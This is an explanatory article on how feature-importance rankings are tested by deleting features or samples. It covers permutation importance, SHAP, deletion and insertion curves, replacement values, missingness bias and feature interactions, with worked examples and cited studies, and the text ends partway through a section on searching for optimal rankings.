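# Testing Feature Importance by Removal: Deleting Features and Deleting Samples

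## Features, samples and what it means for an importance ranking to be valid

In machine learning, *feature importance* refers to scores for how much each input variable matters to a model. Developers use these scores to find errors in a model, lenders can use them to explain why they refused a loan, and biomedical researchers use them to choose variables to study in their own right. Sorting the variables by score gives an *importance ranking*. A ranking can be wrong, so researchers can test it by removing either variables from the model or cases from the data and observing what changes.

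The data usually form a table in which each row is a *sample* (one case) and each column is a *feature* (one input variable). A further column holds the *target*, the quantity the model should predict. For example, *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) uses a bike-rental table with 731 samples and 12 features, including temperature, season and wind speed, and the target is the number of bikes rented per day. A learning algorithm fits the model to some of the rows (the training samples), and the analyst measures the model's error on the rest (the test samples). Images and texts fit the same scheme, with pixels or tokens as the features.

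Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the bike table and ranked its features with two common methods. Both methods put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six, but in different orders.

### How the methods produce a ranking

*Permutation importance* measures how much worse a model performs when a feature's values are randomly shuffled. *Permutation feature importance*, a documentation page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, defines it as the model's original score minus its average score over repeated shuffles of that feature's column.

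*Gini importance* is defined only for models built from decision trees. Each split in a tree should leave groups with more uniform labels, and a feature's Gini importance is the total gain in uniformity from the splits that use it. It is quick to compute, but Nembrini, König and Wright note in *The revival of the Gini importance?* (2018) that it favours features with many possible split points.

*Shapley values* come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the features, and a feature's Shapley value is how much the prediction changes when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP method on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The SHAP values of one prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average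 prediction.

The *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced pixel-by-pixel maps of the gradient for image classifiers. The gradient is zero wherever the output has levelled off, even if the feature raised it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed *integrated gradients* in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to avoid this problem. Their method averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real one, and multiplies the average by the feature's total change. For example, if an output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at x = 2 is 0, but integrated gradients starting from x = 0 attribute the full increase of 1 to x.

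Permutation and Gini importance give one ranking for the whole dataset. The other methods give one ranking for each prediction, and an analyst can average these over many samples.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that permutation importance, SHAP and 24 other explanation methods all simulate the removal of features and record the effect. Three choices define such a method. The first is how to remove a feature: set it to zero, blur it, average over the values it might have taken, or train a separate model without it. The second is which behaviour to measure, such as a single prediction or the error over a dataset. The third is how to combine the effects of removing different subsets of features, of which there are 2^d for a model with d features, into one score per feature. Any combination of these choices is possible, and Covert and colleagues built more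 than 60 new methods this way.

If a method ranks features by removing them, and the test of the ranking also removes them, the method may score well because it shares the test's assumptions. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to tests that perturb a model's inputs, arguing that they may build in a preference for particular methods.

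### Why a ranking needs testing

For most models, nobody knows the correct importance ranking, so a proposed ranking can't be checked against it. Engineers can read every weight in a neural network and run it on any input they like, but they have no agreed way to use that information to determine whether one feature matters more than another. Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) go further in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* and say that the correct order may not exist.

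The methods often disagree, even about the same prediction. Rawal and colleagues explained a neural network's prediction of diabetes for one patient in four ways. The patient's body mass index counted as evidence against diabetes under SHAP but as evidence for it under integrated gradients. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation.

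Asking people which explanation looks right has been common practice, but it does not establish that an importance ranking is valid. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is. If people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was accurate, they would not need the explanation. A strange-looking explanation is also ambiguous. In an image of a cabbage butterfly from Sundararajan and colleagues, some of the credit falls on the leaf, which could be a fault in the method or a sign that the network really uses the leaf.

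Removal replaces human judgment with a measurement, but some of the ambiguity remains. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated faults in the importance method, faults in the model, and side effects of altering the data, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead.

### Three meanings of "valid"

An importance ranking can be "valid" in at least three senses, and a made-up example shows how they differ. Suppose a table has three features: weight in kilograms, weight in pounds, and age. Each has been rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the two weight columns identical. Weight and age are unrelated, and the target, blood pressure, is exactly 2 × weight + age. Model A has learned the formula 2 × kilograms + age, so it ignores pounds.

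*Faithfulness* is how accurately a ranking reflects how much the trained model relies on each feature. For model A, the faithful order is kilograms, age, pounds. Permutation importance recovers this order, because shuffling each column raises the mean squared error by 8 for kilograms, 2 for age and 0 for pounds.

*Task relevance* is how much information a feature carries about the target, whether or not a given model uses it. Weight in kilograms and weight in pounds tie for first by this measure. A ranking that puts pounds last is faithful to model A, but it understates how relevant that feature is to predicting blood pressure.

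*Stability* is how little a ranking changes when the data or the training run changes. Another training run might produce model B, 2 × pounds + age, whose predictions match A's on every real row. Its faithful ranking has pounds at the top and kilograms at the bottom. A third run might use both columns and produce model C, kilograms + pounds + age. Shuffling any one of C's columns raises the error by 2, so all three features tie, even though weight accounts for four-fifths of the variation in blood pressure. Permutation importance is faithful to each model but unstable across them. Alphabetical order is perfectly stable but not faithful, because it doesn't depend on the model.

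Models A, B and C belong to what *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) calls a Rashomon set, the set of all models whose expected error is within a small margin of a reference model's. Ordinary choices about how to clean the data or which variables to include can determine which of these models an analyst gets. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) therefore proposes measuring a feature's importance across the whole set.

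Faithfulness and task relevance can also call for different importance scores on real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two versions of Shapley values. The *interventional* version fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, while the *observational* version uses values that tend to accompany the known ones. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on a health survey of 25,535 people, without body mass index as an input. The interventional version gave body mass index no importance, but the observational version gave it some because it correlates with features the model used, such as waist circumference.

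They then tried each version on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted loan defaults, and they set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average value. Predicted risk fell much further under the interventional ranking. This is nearly guaranteed for a linear model, because the interventional score is the change in output from setting the feature to its mean. The second task is more informative because the relevant features were known. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few features from each correlated group and drop the others. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes. They conclude that the right version depends on whether the user wants to be true to the model or true to the data.

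A user who has settled on faithfulness still has to choose how to measure it. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that any two of three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### Four things to remove

An analyst can remove features or samples, and can do either with or without training a new model. That gives four designs.

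| Design | What the analyst removes | What the analyst observes | Meaning of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature deletion, fixed model | Feature values in the model's inputs | Change in the same model's output or accuracy | Faithfulness |
| Feature deletion with retraining | Whole features, before training a new model | Accuracy of the new model, or the order of the features that remain | Task relevance; stability, if the analyst compares rankings |
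| Training-sample deletion | Rows, before training a new model | Whether the ranking, or a claim based on it, survives in the new model | Stability |
| Test-sample deletion | Rows that go into the importance scores; the model stays the same | Whether the ranking, or a claim based on it, survives | Stability for a fixed model |

The first two designs can lead to opposite conclusions about the same feature. Replacing kilograms with its average in model A's inputs raises the mean squared error by 4. Dropping the kilograms column and retraining does not raise the error, because the new model uses pounds. Retraining without pounds doesn't raise it either, while retraining without age raises it by 1. *Leave-one-covariate-out*, which scores each feature by retraining without it, would therefore rank age first and score both versions of weight at zero.

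That result is correct only as a measure of what the column adds when all the others are present. Ewald and colleagues distinguish this from what a feature reveals on its own, and they stress that no single score measures both. Claims of task relevance should therefore specify whether the feature is relevant alone or given the rest. Retraining also changes the model being studied, so Shanklin and colleagues exclude ROAR, a well-known retraining test, from their framework, which covers only evaluations of a fixed model.

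Deleting samples keeps all the features but changes the data used to rank them. Deleting training samples changes the model, which may change the ranking. If test samples are deleted instead, any change in the ranking comes from the choice of cases used for scoring. Gini importance cannot change in that case, because it is calculated from the training data. Lee and colleagues, who call their two procedures feature cutting and data cutting, retrain after each cut and compare the new ranking with the original.

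### Interaction, redundancy and distribution shift

Three properties of data and models complicate all of these designs.

An *interaction* is present when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. For example, suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, then either one alone gives no information about the light, but the two together determine it. Deleting one switch from a model that uses both reduces its accuracy from 100% to 50%, and deleting the other causes no further loss, so the entire loss is attributed to whichever switch is deleted first.

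*Redundancy* means that two or more features or samples carry the same information, so one can stand in for another. The two weight columns are redundant, as are two scans of the same patient taken a minute apart. Deleting one of those scans from the training data may change very little. Redundancy can also hide importance in a fixed model. In model C, replacing either kilograms or pounds with its average raises the error by 1, but replacing both raises it by 4.

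*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. Deletion can cause it. If an analyst shuffles the kilograms column but leaves the pounds column alone, the table can list someone as weighing both 50 kilograms and 200 pounds. No training sample looked like that, so nothing in training determined how the model should respond. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same concern about images. When an analyst scrambles the top-ranked pixels, the score may drop simply because the network was not trained on anything like the result.

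Ewald and colleagues give an extreme case in which two features are exact copies of each other and unrelated to the target, and the model predicts the first minus the second. On real data this difference is always zero, so the features don't affect the prediction. But shuffling the first feature raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3, so permutation importance gives it a score of 2 even though it is useless for the task.

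A milder form of this appeared in a model they actually trained. Two of its five features were near-copies of each other and unrelated to the target, yet the fitted linear model included 0.36 times the first minus 0.36 times the second, and permutation importance marked both as relevant. Whether this is an error is disputable. The formula contains both features, so the score is in one sense true to the model. Rawal and colleagues would still reject the score, because they hold that an explanation of behaviour on real data should not depend on what the model does with inputs that never occur.

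## Deleting features from a trained model

The most direct way to test an importance ranking is to remove information from the trained model's inputs while leaving the model unchanged. If the model relies mainly on the top-ranked features, removing those first should change its output quickly.

### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Rank the features of a sample with the explanation method under test.
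2. Swap the top-ranked feature, or the top few, for a *replacement value*, such as zero, the feature's average, a blurred patch or a random value.
3. Run the altered sample through the unchanged model and record the output.
4. Continue down the ranking, recording the output after each removal.
5. Plot the output against the share of features removed, then draw a second curve for removals in random order.

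The plot is called a *deletion curve*, and the area under it is the *deletion area*. Most models accept only complete inputs, so a deleted feature needs a replacement value.

For example, suppose the model is f = 4a + 3b + 2c + d, all four features of the sample equal 1, and deleted features are replaced with zero.

| Order of removal | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Deletion area |
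|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: a, b, c, d | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Random (average of all 24 orders) | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 20 |
| Reversed: d, c, b, a | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 25 |

The areas are those under straight lines joining the points, with each removal counting as one unit of width. The evidence for the correct ranking is the gap of 5 between its area and that of the random order. A falling curve alone is not evidence, because every order ends at zero. A small mistake in the ranking changes the area only slightly, so swapping a and b gives an area of 16.

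To test a method on a whole dataset, analysts average the curves of many samples, or remove the same features from every sample and track the model's accuracy.

### From pixels to words

An early version of the test used images of handwritten digits. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method that passes a network's output score backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels. The researchers then flipped pixels in order of their scores. In one test, they took images of 3s and flipped the pixels that counted most against classifying them as 8s. Once they had flipped enough pixels, the network classified the images as 8s.

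Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended this test to colour photographs. They replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant square, until they had replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They summarised the result as the *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC), which is the average drop in the output:

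AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the sum, for k = 0 to L, of [f(original image) − f(image after k replacements)], averaged over all images

Here L is the number of replacements. A higher AOPC is better. In the four-feature example, AOPC is 6 for the correct order, 5 for random order and 4 for the reverse order.

Samek and colleagues compared three explanation methods with random order on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best on all three. Gradient maps did worse than random order on SUN397 but at first did better than random order on MIT Places. Both tests used the same classifier, trained on MIT Places images, and Samek and colleagues suggest that gradients are less informative on images unlike the training data.

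*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) paired deletion with the opposite test, *insertion*. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels from most to least important, so a larger area under the curve is better. If both tests used the same replacement value, the insertion curve would be the deletion curve of the reversed ranking, read backwards. In the example, restoring a, b, c and d in turn gives 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, with an area of 25.

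RISE is an explanation method that scores pixels by blacking out random parts of an image. Its deletion area was 0.108 on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The next best method, LIME, had a deletion area of 0.122. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on partly masked copies of the image. One weakness of the comparison is that RISE and the deletion test both set pixels to zero, so the method shares the test's assumptions. Another is that the results include no random deletion order, so they don't show how much better than chance any method is.

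That omission can matter. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) includes a random ranking in its insertion results for 2,000 images and four classifiers. Random order scored higher than occlusion, a well-known method that covers one patch at a time, on three of the four classifiers. On the first, the area under the insertion curve was 0.233 for random order and 0.154 for occlusion.

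Deletion and insertion can also favour different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that insertion gives higher scores to maps that spread importance widely, because they bring in useful secondary details early. RISE does best on insertion, while the paper's own method does best on deletion. The paper argues for deletion because it tests the model near the original image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank one.

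For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, released a set of language tasks in which human annotators had marked the passages that support each answer. Two measures associated with this benchmark test whether the selected words matter to the model:

comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without the selected words)

sufficiency = f(full text) − f(selected words alone)

Here f is the probability the model assigns to the class it originally predicted. A good selection has high comprehensiveness, because removing the words lowers this probability, and low sufficiency, because the words alone nearly reproduce it. In the four-feature example, selecting a and b gives a comprehensiveness of 10 − 3 = 7 and a sufficiency of 10 − 7 = 3. Each measure corresponds to one point on a deletion or insertion curve, so researchers often average over several selection sizes. *The Out-of-Distribution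 Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

### Recent uses and their baselines

Researchers now apply these tests beyond images and text, but not always with a random baseline. Shamim, Kodera and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable Federated Intrusion Detection Framework for SDN Using Distributed Key Generation*, trained a neural network to detect attacks on computer networks and ranked its features with SHAP. The detector's accuracy fell from 99.95% with all features to about 95% when they masked the top feature, nearly 65% with the top two masked, and 54–55% with the top five masked.

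Shamim and colleagues conclude that the SHAP ranking is faithful, arguing that masking the top features of an unreliable ranking would have reduced accuracy less. That conclusion requires a comparison with masking random features, which their account of the test doesn't include. The account also omits what replaced the masked features. Half of the test samples are attacks, so the 54–55% accuracy after masking is only slightly better than guessing. Masking any five features might have had a similar effect if the detector is sensitive to altered inputs in general.

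In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) compared the attribution ranking with random order. The model predicts daily grocery sales rather than class probabilities, so Kechyn measured how far the forecast moved as inputs were removed. Across 30 randomly chosen sales series, the ranking beat random order by an average of 0.217 on deletion and 0.271 on insertion. Both gaps were statistically significant but varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44. If the gaps were normally distributed, the ranking would do worse than random order on about 18% of series for deletion and 27% for insertion.

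An average can hide differences between samples. In *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) corrupted the 15% of points that a version of SHAP ranked highest in synthetic time series. The classifier's score, normalised to its original value, fell by 0.66 on average, but for some series it barely changed. The ranking may have missed the points the classifier was using, or those series may have been such clear cases that losing the points made little difference.

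Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, used stricter controls on a weather model with about 4.8 million input values. They ranked the inputs with integrated gradients and replaced them with their training averages. As baselines, they tried removing inputs in random order and removing those with the largest values first. The second baseline is harder to beat because replacing an extreme value with the average changes the input most. They also never removed the target variable's most recent value at the target location. The network copies that value straight to its output, so any ranking that put it first would have looked faithful.

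Lucatelli and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients finds the inputs that drive the forecast, not merely the largest ones. However, the method and the test are not fully independent, because their integrated gradients start from each variable's long-term average, which is close to the value the test uses to replace inputs.

### Choosing a replacement value

The replacement value can change which ranking counts as correct. Suppose the training average of feature a in the four-feature example is 0.9 and the other three averages are 0. Replacing a with zero lowers the output by 4, more than any other feature, but replacing it with its average lowers the output by only 0.4, less than any other feature. The first replacement measures what a contributes compared with its absence, and the second measures its contribution compared with a typical sample.

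For images, the choice of replacement can also affect which objects the model detects. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier can classify an oval region restored on a plain background as a balloon. They therefore use a blurred background for insertion, which avoids sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

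The colour used to replace deleted parts of an image also affects which regions rank as most important. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, ran LIME on a ResNet-50 with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked regions for every pair of colours. The regions agreed little more than randomly chosen ones would.

A more principled option is to replace the missing features with values that tend to occur with the remaining ones, and to average the model's output over those values. Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. It makes the altered inputs more realistic, but it requires a good model of the data.

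Realistic replacements can also hide what a model relies on. Model A from the previous section predicts blood pressure from weight in kilograms and ignores the column that gives the same weight in pounds. If an analyst deletes kilograms and fills it in from pounds, the filled-in value is exact and the error doesn't rise, even though model A relies on kilograms most. This replacement shifts the test from faithfulness towards task relevance.

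### When the altered inputs are unlike the training data

Most replacement values cause distribution shift, so a large drop in the output may not mean that the model lost information it was using.

Jain and colleagues measured this effect, which they call *missingness bias*. They blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in photographs and ran a ResNet-50 on them. When they blacked out half of each image at random, many of the predictions were for a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, seemingly because of the black squares themselves. The predictions also changed quickly when they blacked out the least important squares first. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, the predictions were largely unrelated to the original object.

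They then checked whether a deletion test could still distinguish good rankings from bad ones. They removed the top-ranked regions under four rankings and counted how often the prediction changed:

- LIME applied to the ResNet-50 itself
- LIME applied to a second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start
- LIME applied to a network with a different design
- a random ranking

Masking features in the order given by each of the four rankings changed the predictions at about the same rate. The damage from masking was larger than any difference between the rankings, so in this case the comparison with the random baseline showed that the test had failed as well as the explanation.

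A random baseline doesn't fully control for the strangeness of the altered inputs. One ranking might delete features in more disruptive shapes than another, and so score well without being more faithful. In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) check for this by measuring how much each deletion alters the input. They describe a surveillance video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, and regenerate the detector's input features with parts of the graph missing. Removing the chains that lead to outcomes changed the scores of all six detectors far more than removing the same number of random nodes, although both altered the features by about the same amount.

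This is better evidence than a comparison matched only on the number of features removed. But the result also depends on how they trained the graph encoder. Without a training objective that pushes apart the encodings of the complete and cut-down graphs, the two kinds of deletion became indistinguishable.

Hase and colleagues question the usual way of stating the problem. They argue that when an analyst replaces some of a fixed model's input features and its output drops, the replacement clearly caused the drop. Training on masked inputs might have changed the response, but only by producing a different model.

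Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to show how the model has learned to treat features as evidence, but a model's response to inputs unlike its training data depends heavily on its random starting weights and on design choices. They give the example of a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves just a mask symbol, which never appeared in training. Each word's importance is then the model's output for that word minus its output for the symbol, and nothing in the training data determined the output for the symbol.

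### Teaching models about missing features

One remedy is to use a model that can process an image with parts missing. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them as a set of *tokens*, so an analyst can drop some without putting anything in their place. When Jain and colleagues did this, the model kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the image. As expected in the four-way comparison, removing tokens in the order given by the model's own LIME ranking changed its predictions fastest, while removing them in random order changed few. This remedy needs no retraining, but it works only for models that accept incomplete sets of tokens.

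Other remedies train the model on inputs with missing features. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. This lowered test accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made the models much less sensitive to missing words.

They also compared established explanation methods with *random search*, which tries many random selections of words and keeps the one with the best test score. With equal computing budgets, the only method that consistently beat random search was another search procedure, which they had designed. This result shows that established methods often miss selections that a simple search can find. It doesn't show that the explanations found by search are better in other respects, because both kinds of search optimise the test score directly.

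In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) take the same approach with images, setting random pixels and small squares to zero during training. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101, a collection of food pictures.

They then scored explanation methods by the area between two curves, one for removing the least important pixels first and one for removing the most important first. In the four-feature example, the correct ranking would score 25 − 15 = 10. The table shows some of their results on Food101. A *signed* method distinguishes pixels that support the predicted class from pixels that count against it, and an *unsigned* one does not. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

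| Explanation method | Standard training | Training with masked images |
|---|---|---|
| Squared SmoothGrad (unsigned) | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| SmoothGrad × input (signed) | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Integrated gradients (unsigned) | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Integrated gradients (signed) | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient × input (signed) | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Signed integrated gradients and gradient × input had the two lowest scores of the nine methods under standard training, but ranked second and third after training with masked images. Brocki and Chung attribute the change to the removal of masking artefacts. Deleting pixels that count against a class should raise the model's output for that class. The output did rise at first in the model trained with masked images, but it fell immediately in the standard model.

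This is persuasive evidence that artefacts had distorted the original scores. But the new training also changed the model, and Brocki and Chung computed new explanations for it. The two columns therefore contain scores for different explanations of different models, and the second doesn't show which method best explains the first model.

All of these training-based remedies change the model being tested. If developers deploy the model trained on masked inputs, the test applies to the model in use, but that model is slightly less accurate than the standard one. If they deploy the standard model, the test describes a similar model instead of the one in use. F-Fidelity, a related method, fine-tunes an existing classifier on randomly masked inputs, which takes less compute than training from scratch but still changes the model.

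EVAL-X trains a separate model just to evaluate explanations. That model can make sensible predictions from incomplete inputs, but Hase and colleagues object that its scores may not reflect how faithful an explanation is to the original model. For example, an evaluator trained on the blood pressure data could predict well from pounds alone, so it would give a good score to an explanation that selects pounds, even though model A never uses that feature.

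### Controlling how much text remains

Language models raise a further problem, because explanation methods differ in how many words they score highly. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a softer alternative to deleting a fixed number of words. Each word survives with a probability equal to its importance score, which must lie between 0 and 1. If a word doesn't survive, the test sets its *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, to zero. Two scores then measure the effect on the model's probabilities for the next word:

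Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D₁) / D₀

Soft-NC = D₂ / D₀

Each D is a distance between the model's original probabilities and its probabilities after the change. For D₀, every word is zeroed. For D₁, each word is kept with probability equal to its score, and for D₂, with probability 1 minus its score. Soft-NS is a version of sufficiency and Soft-NC is a version of comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both.

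Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these measures reward methods for giving high scores to many words. On film reviews, with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, random importance scores kept an average of 80 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.132. Four gradient-based methods kept between 18 and 21 words and had a Soft-NS between 0.086 and 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method scored higher than random, with a Soft-NS of 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

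Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a common power, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.25. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 2.8 words on average and the second about 2.1. Squaring the first method's scores makes the two identical, so both methods get the same result on the corrected test. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

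After the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both language models tested, averaged over five datasets. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat at least two established methods on each model. Most methods beat random scores only when π, the fraction of the text kept for sufficiency or removed for comprehensiveness, was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan could not tell whether this was because the models need a lot of context or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

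## How interactions between features affect deletion scores

A deletion score is easiest to interpret when the model is *additive*, meaning that each feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. The model 4a + 3b + 2c + d is additive, so deleting feature a lowers the output by 4 no matter which features have already been deleted. When features interact, the effect of deleting one depends on which others are already gone.

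### OR and AND

Suppose a model has two features, a and b. Both equal 1 in the sample, and the analyst replaces deleted features with 0.

Suppose a model has two features, both equal to 1, and deleting a feature sets it to 0. An OR model outputs 1 if at least one feature is 1, so deleting either feature alone doesn't change the output, but deleting both changes it to 0. An AND model outputs 1 only if both features are 1, so deleting either one changes the output to 0, and deleting the other has no further effect.

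Deleting each feature alone gives both features a score of 0 in the OR model and 1 in the AND model. These scores add up to 0 and 2, although deleting both features lowers the output by 1 in either model. Shapley values give each feature ½ in both models, so they add up to 1 as they should, but they don't distinguish OR from AND.

Insertion reverses the pattern seen with deletion. Restoring one feature to a blank input recovers all of the OR model's output but none of the AND model's.

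### Splitting the area into main effects and interactions

In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) derived a formula for how interactions affect the score. The formula is simplest for insertion, where the analyst starts from the replacement values and restores the features one at a time. They define the area as the sum of the model's outputs at each step, including the first and last. This sum differs from the area under the plotted curve only by a constant that does not depend on the order in which the features are restored.

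The *main effect* of a feature, Δ(i), is the change in output from restoring it alone. The interaction of a pair, Δ(i, j), is the change from restoring both, minus the two main effects. The interaction of a larger set is the change from restoring the whole set, minus the main effects and interactions of all the smaller sets inside it. The OR model has two main effects of 1 and an interaction of −1, while the AND model has two main effects of 0 and an interaction of +1.

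With n features, the formula is:

area = (n + 1) × starting output + the sum, over all sets of features, of (n + 1 − position of the set's last member) × Δ(set)

An interaction affects the model's output only after the analyst has restored all the features involved. A feature restored first therefore contributes its main effect to n of the outputs, but a pair restored first and second contributes its interaction to only n − 1. The insertion area is larger when a ranking places all the features of each positive interaction early and at least one feature of each negative interaction late.

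### When the Shapley order is best

In an additive model, all interactions are zero, so each feature's Shapley value equals its main effect. Sorting the features by Shapley value then gives the largest possible insertion area and the smallest possible deletion area.

Hama and colleagues proved that the Shapley order is also optimal for any increasing function of an additive model. Logistic regression, the best-known example, adds up contributions to the log-odds and converts the total into a probability. This conversion creates interactions between features. If the log-odds start at −3, a feature that adds 2 raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.27. If another feature has already added 3, the same feature raises it from 0.50 to 0.88.

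The order stays the same because swapping two neighbouring features in a ranking changes only the point between them on the curve. That point is always higher when the feature with the larger contribution comes first.

For other models, the Shapley order does not always give the largest insertion area. Hama and colleagues give an example with three features whose main effects are 3, 2 and 1. The first two features have an interaction A, which can be any value between −2 and −1. Shapley values divide an interaction equally among its members, so if A = −1.5, the features' Shapley values are 3 − 0.75 = 2.25, 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and 1. With a starting output of 0, the Shapley order (1, 2, 3) has an insertion area of 11, while (1, 3, 2) has an area of 11.5, because after feature 1 is inserted, feature 2 adds only 0.5 and feature 3 adds 1.

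The deletion areas for the same model point the other way:

| Order | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3), by Shapley value | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 | 4.5, 3, 1, 0 | 8.5 |
| (1, 3, 2) | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 11.5 | 4.5, 3, 2, 0 | 9.5 |
| Average of all six orders | 0, 2, 3.5, 4.5 | 10 | 4.5, 3.5, 2, 0 | 10 |
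| Straight line | 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 | 9 | 4.5, 3, 1.5, 0 | 9 |

Once feature 1 is gone, feature 2 no longer overlaps with anything, so deleting it lowers the output by its full main effect of 2. Different rankings therefore score best on the two tests, even with the same model, sample and replacement values. Hama and colleagues don't consider either the area or the Shapley value wrong. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over many sets of other features, while the area uses only one of those sets for each feature.

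### Why a straight line is a poor baseline

In regression, the output may start and end far from zero, so Hama and colleagues measure the area between the deletion curve and a straight line joining the first and last outputs. This line is also the average curve for random deletion orders when the model is additive, but not when features interact.

In a random order, a single feature's average position is (n + 1)/2, halfway through. The last member of a pair comes later, at 2(n + 1)/3 on average. Positive interactions therefore pull the average insertion curve below the line, and negative ones push it above. The expected gap between the insertion area under random order and the area under the line is:

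(n + 1)/2 × the sum, over all sets of features, of (1 − k)/(1 + k) × Δ(set)

where k is the number of features in the set. In the three-feature example this is 2 × (−1/3) × (−1.5) = 1, which matches the gap between 10 and 9 in the table. A ranking with an insertion area of 9.5 would beat the line and still be worse than chance.

This happened in an experiment with a neural network trained to predict the mass produced in electron collisions from 16 features. Each collision's features were replaced with those of another collision chosen at random. On insertion, random order scored 3.8 above the line. Ranking by the plain gradient scored 1.7, which is above the line but worse than random order. On deletion, random order scored −3.8, so a method that scored only 1.8 beat random order by 5.6. When the replacement was a similar collision instead, random order stayed within 0.4 of the line.

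Hama and colleagues suggest adding the insertion and deletion scores, because the sum averages zero over random orders whatever the interactions. In the three-feature example, the Shapley order scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and the order (1, 3, 2) scores 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. Reporting the random baseline for each test also solves the problem and keeps any disagreement between the two tests visible.

### Searching for the ranking with the best score

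If a good deletion score is evidence of a good explanation, one could skip the explanation method and search for the feature ranking with the best score. Wang and Wang (2024) did this with a framework called TRACE in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*. They observe that the score depends only on the order of the features, not on their importance values, so they only need to find the best order.

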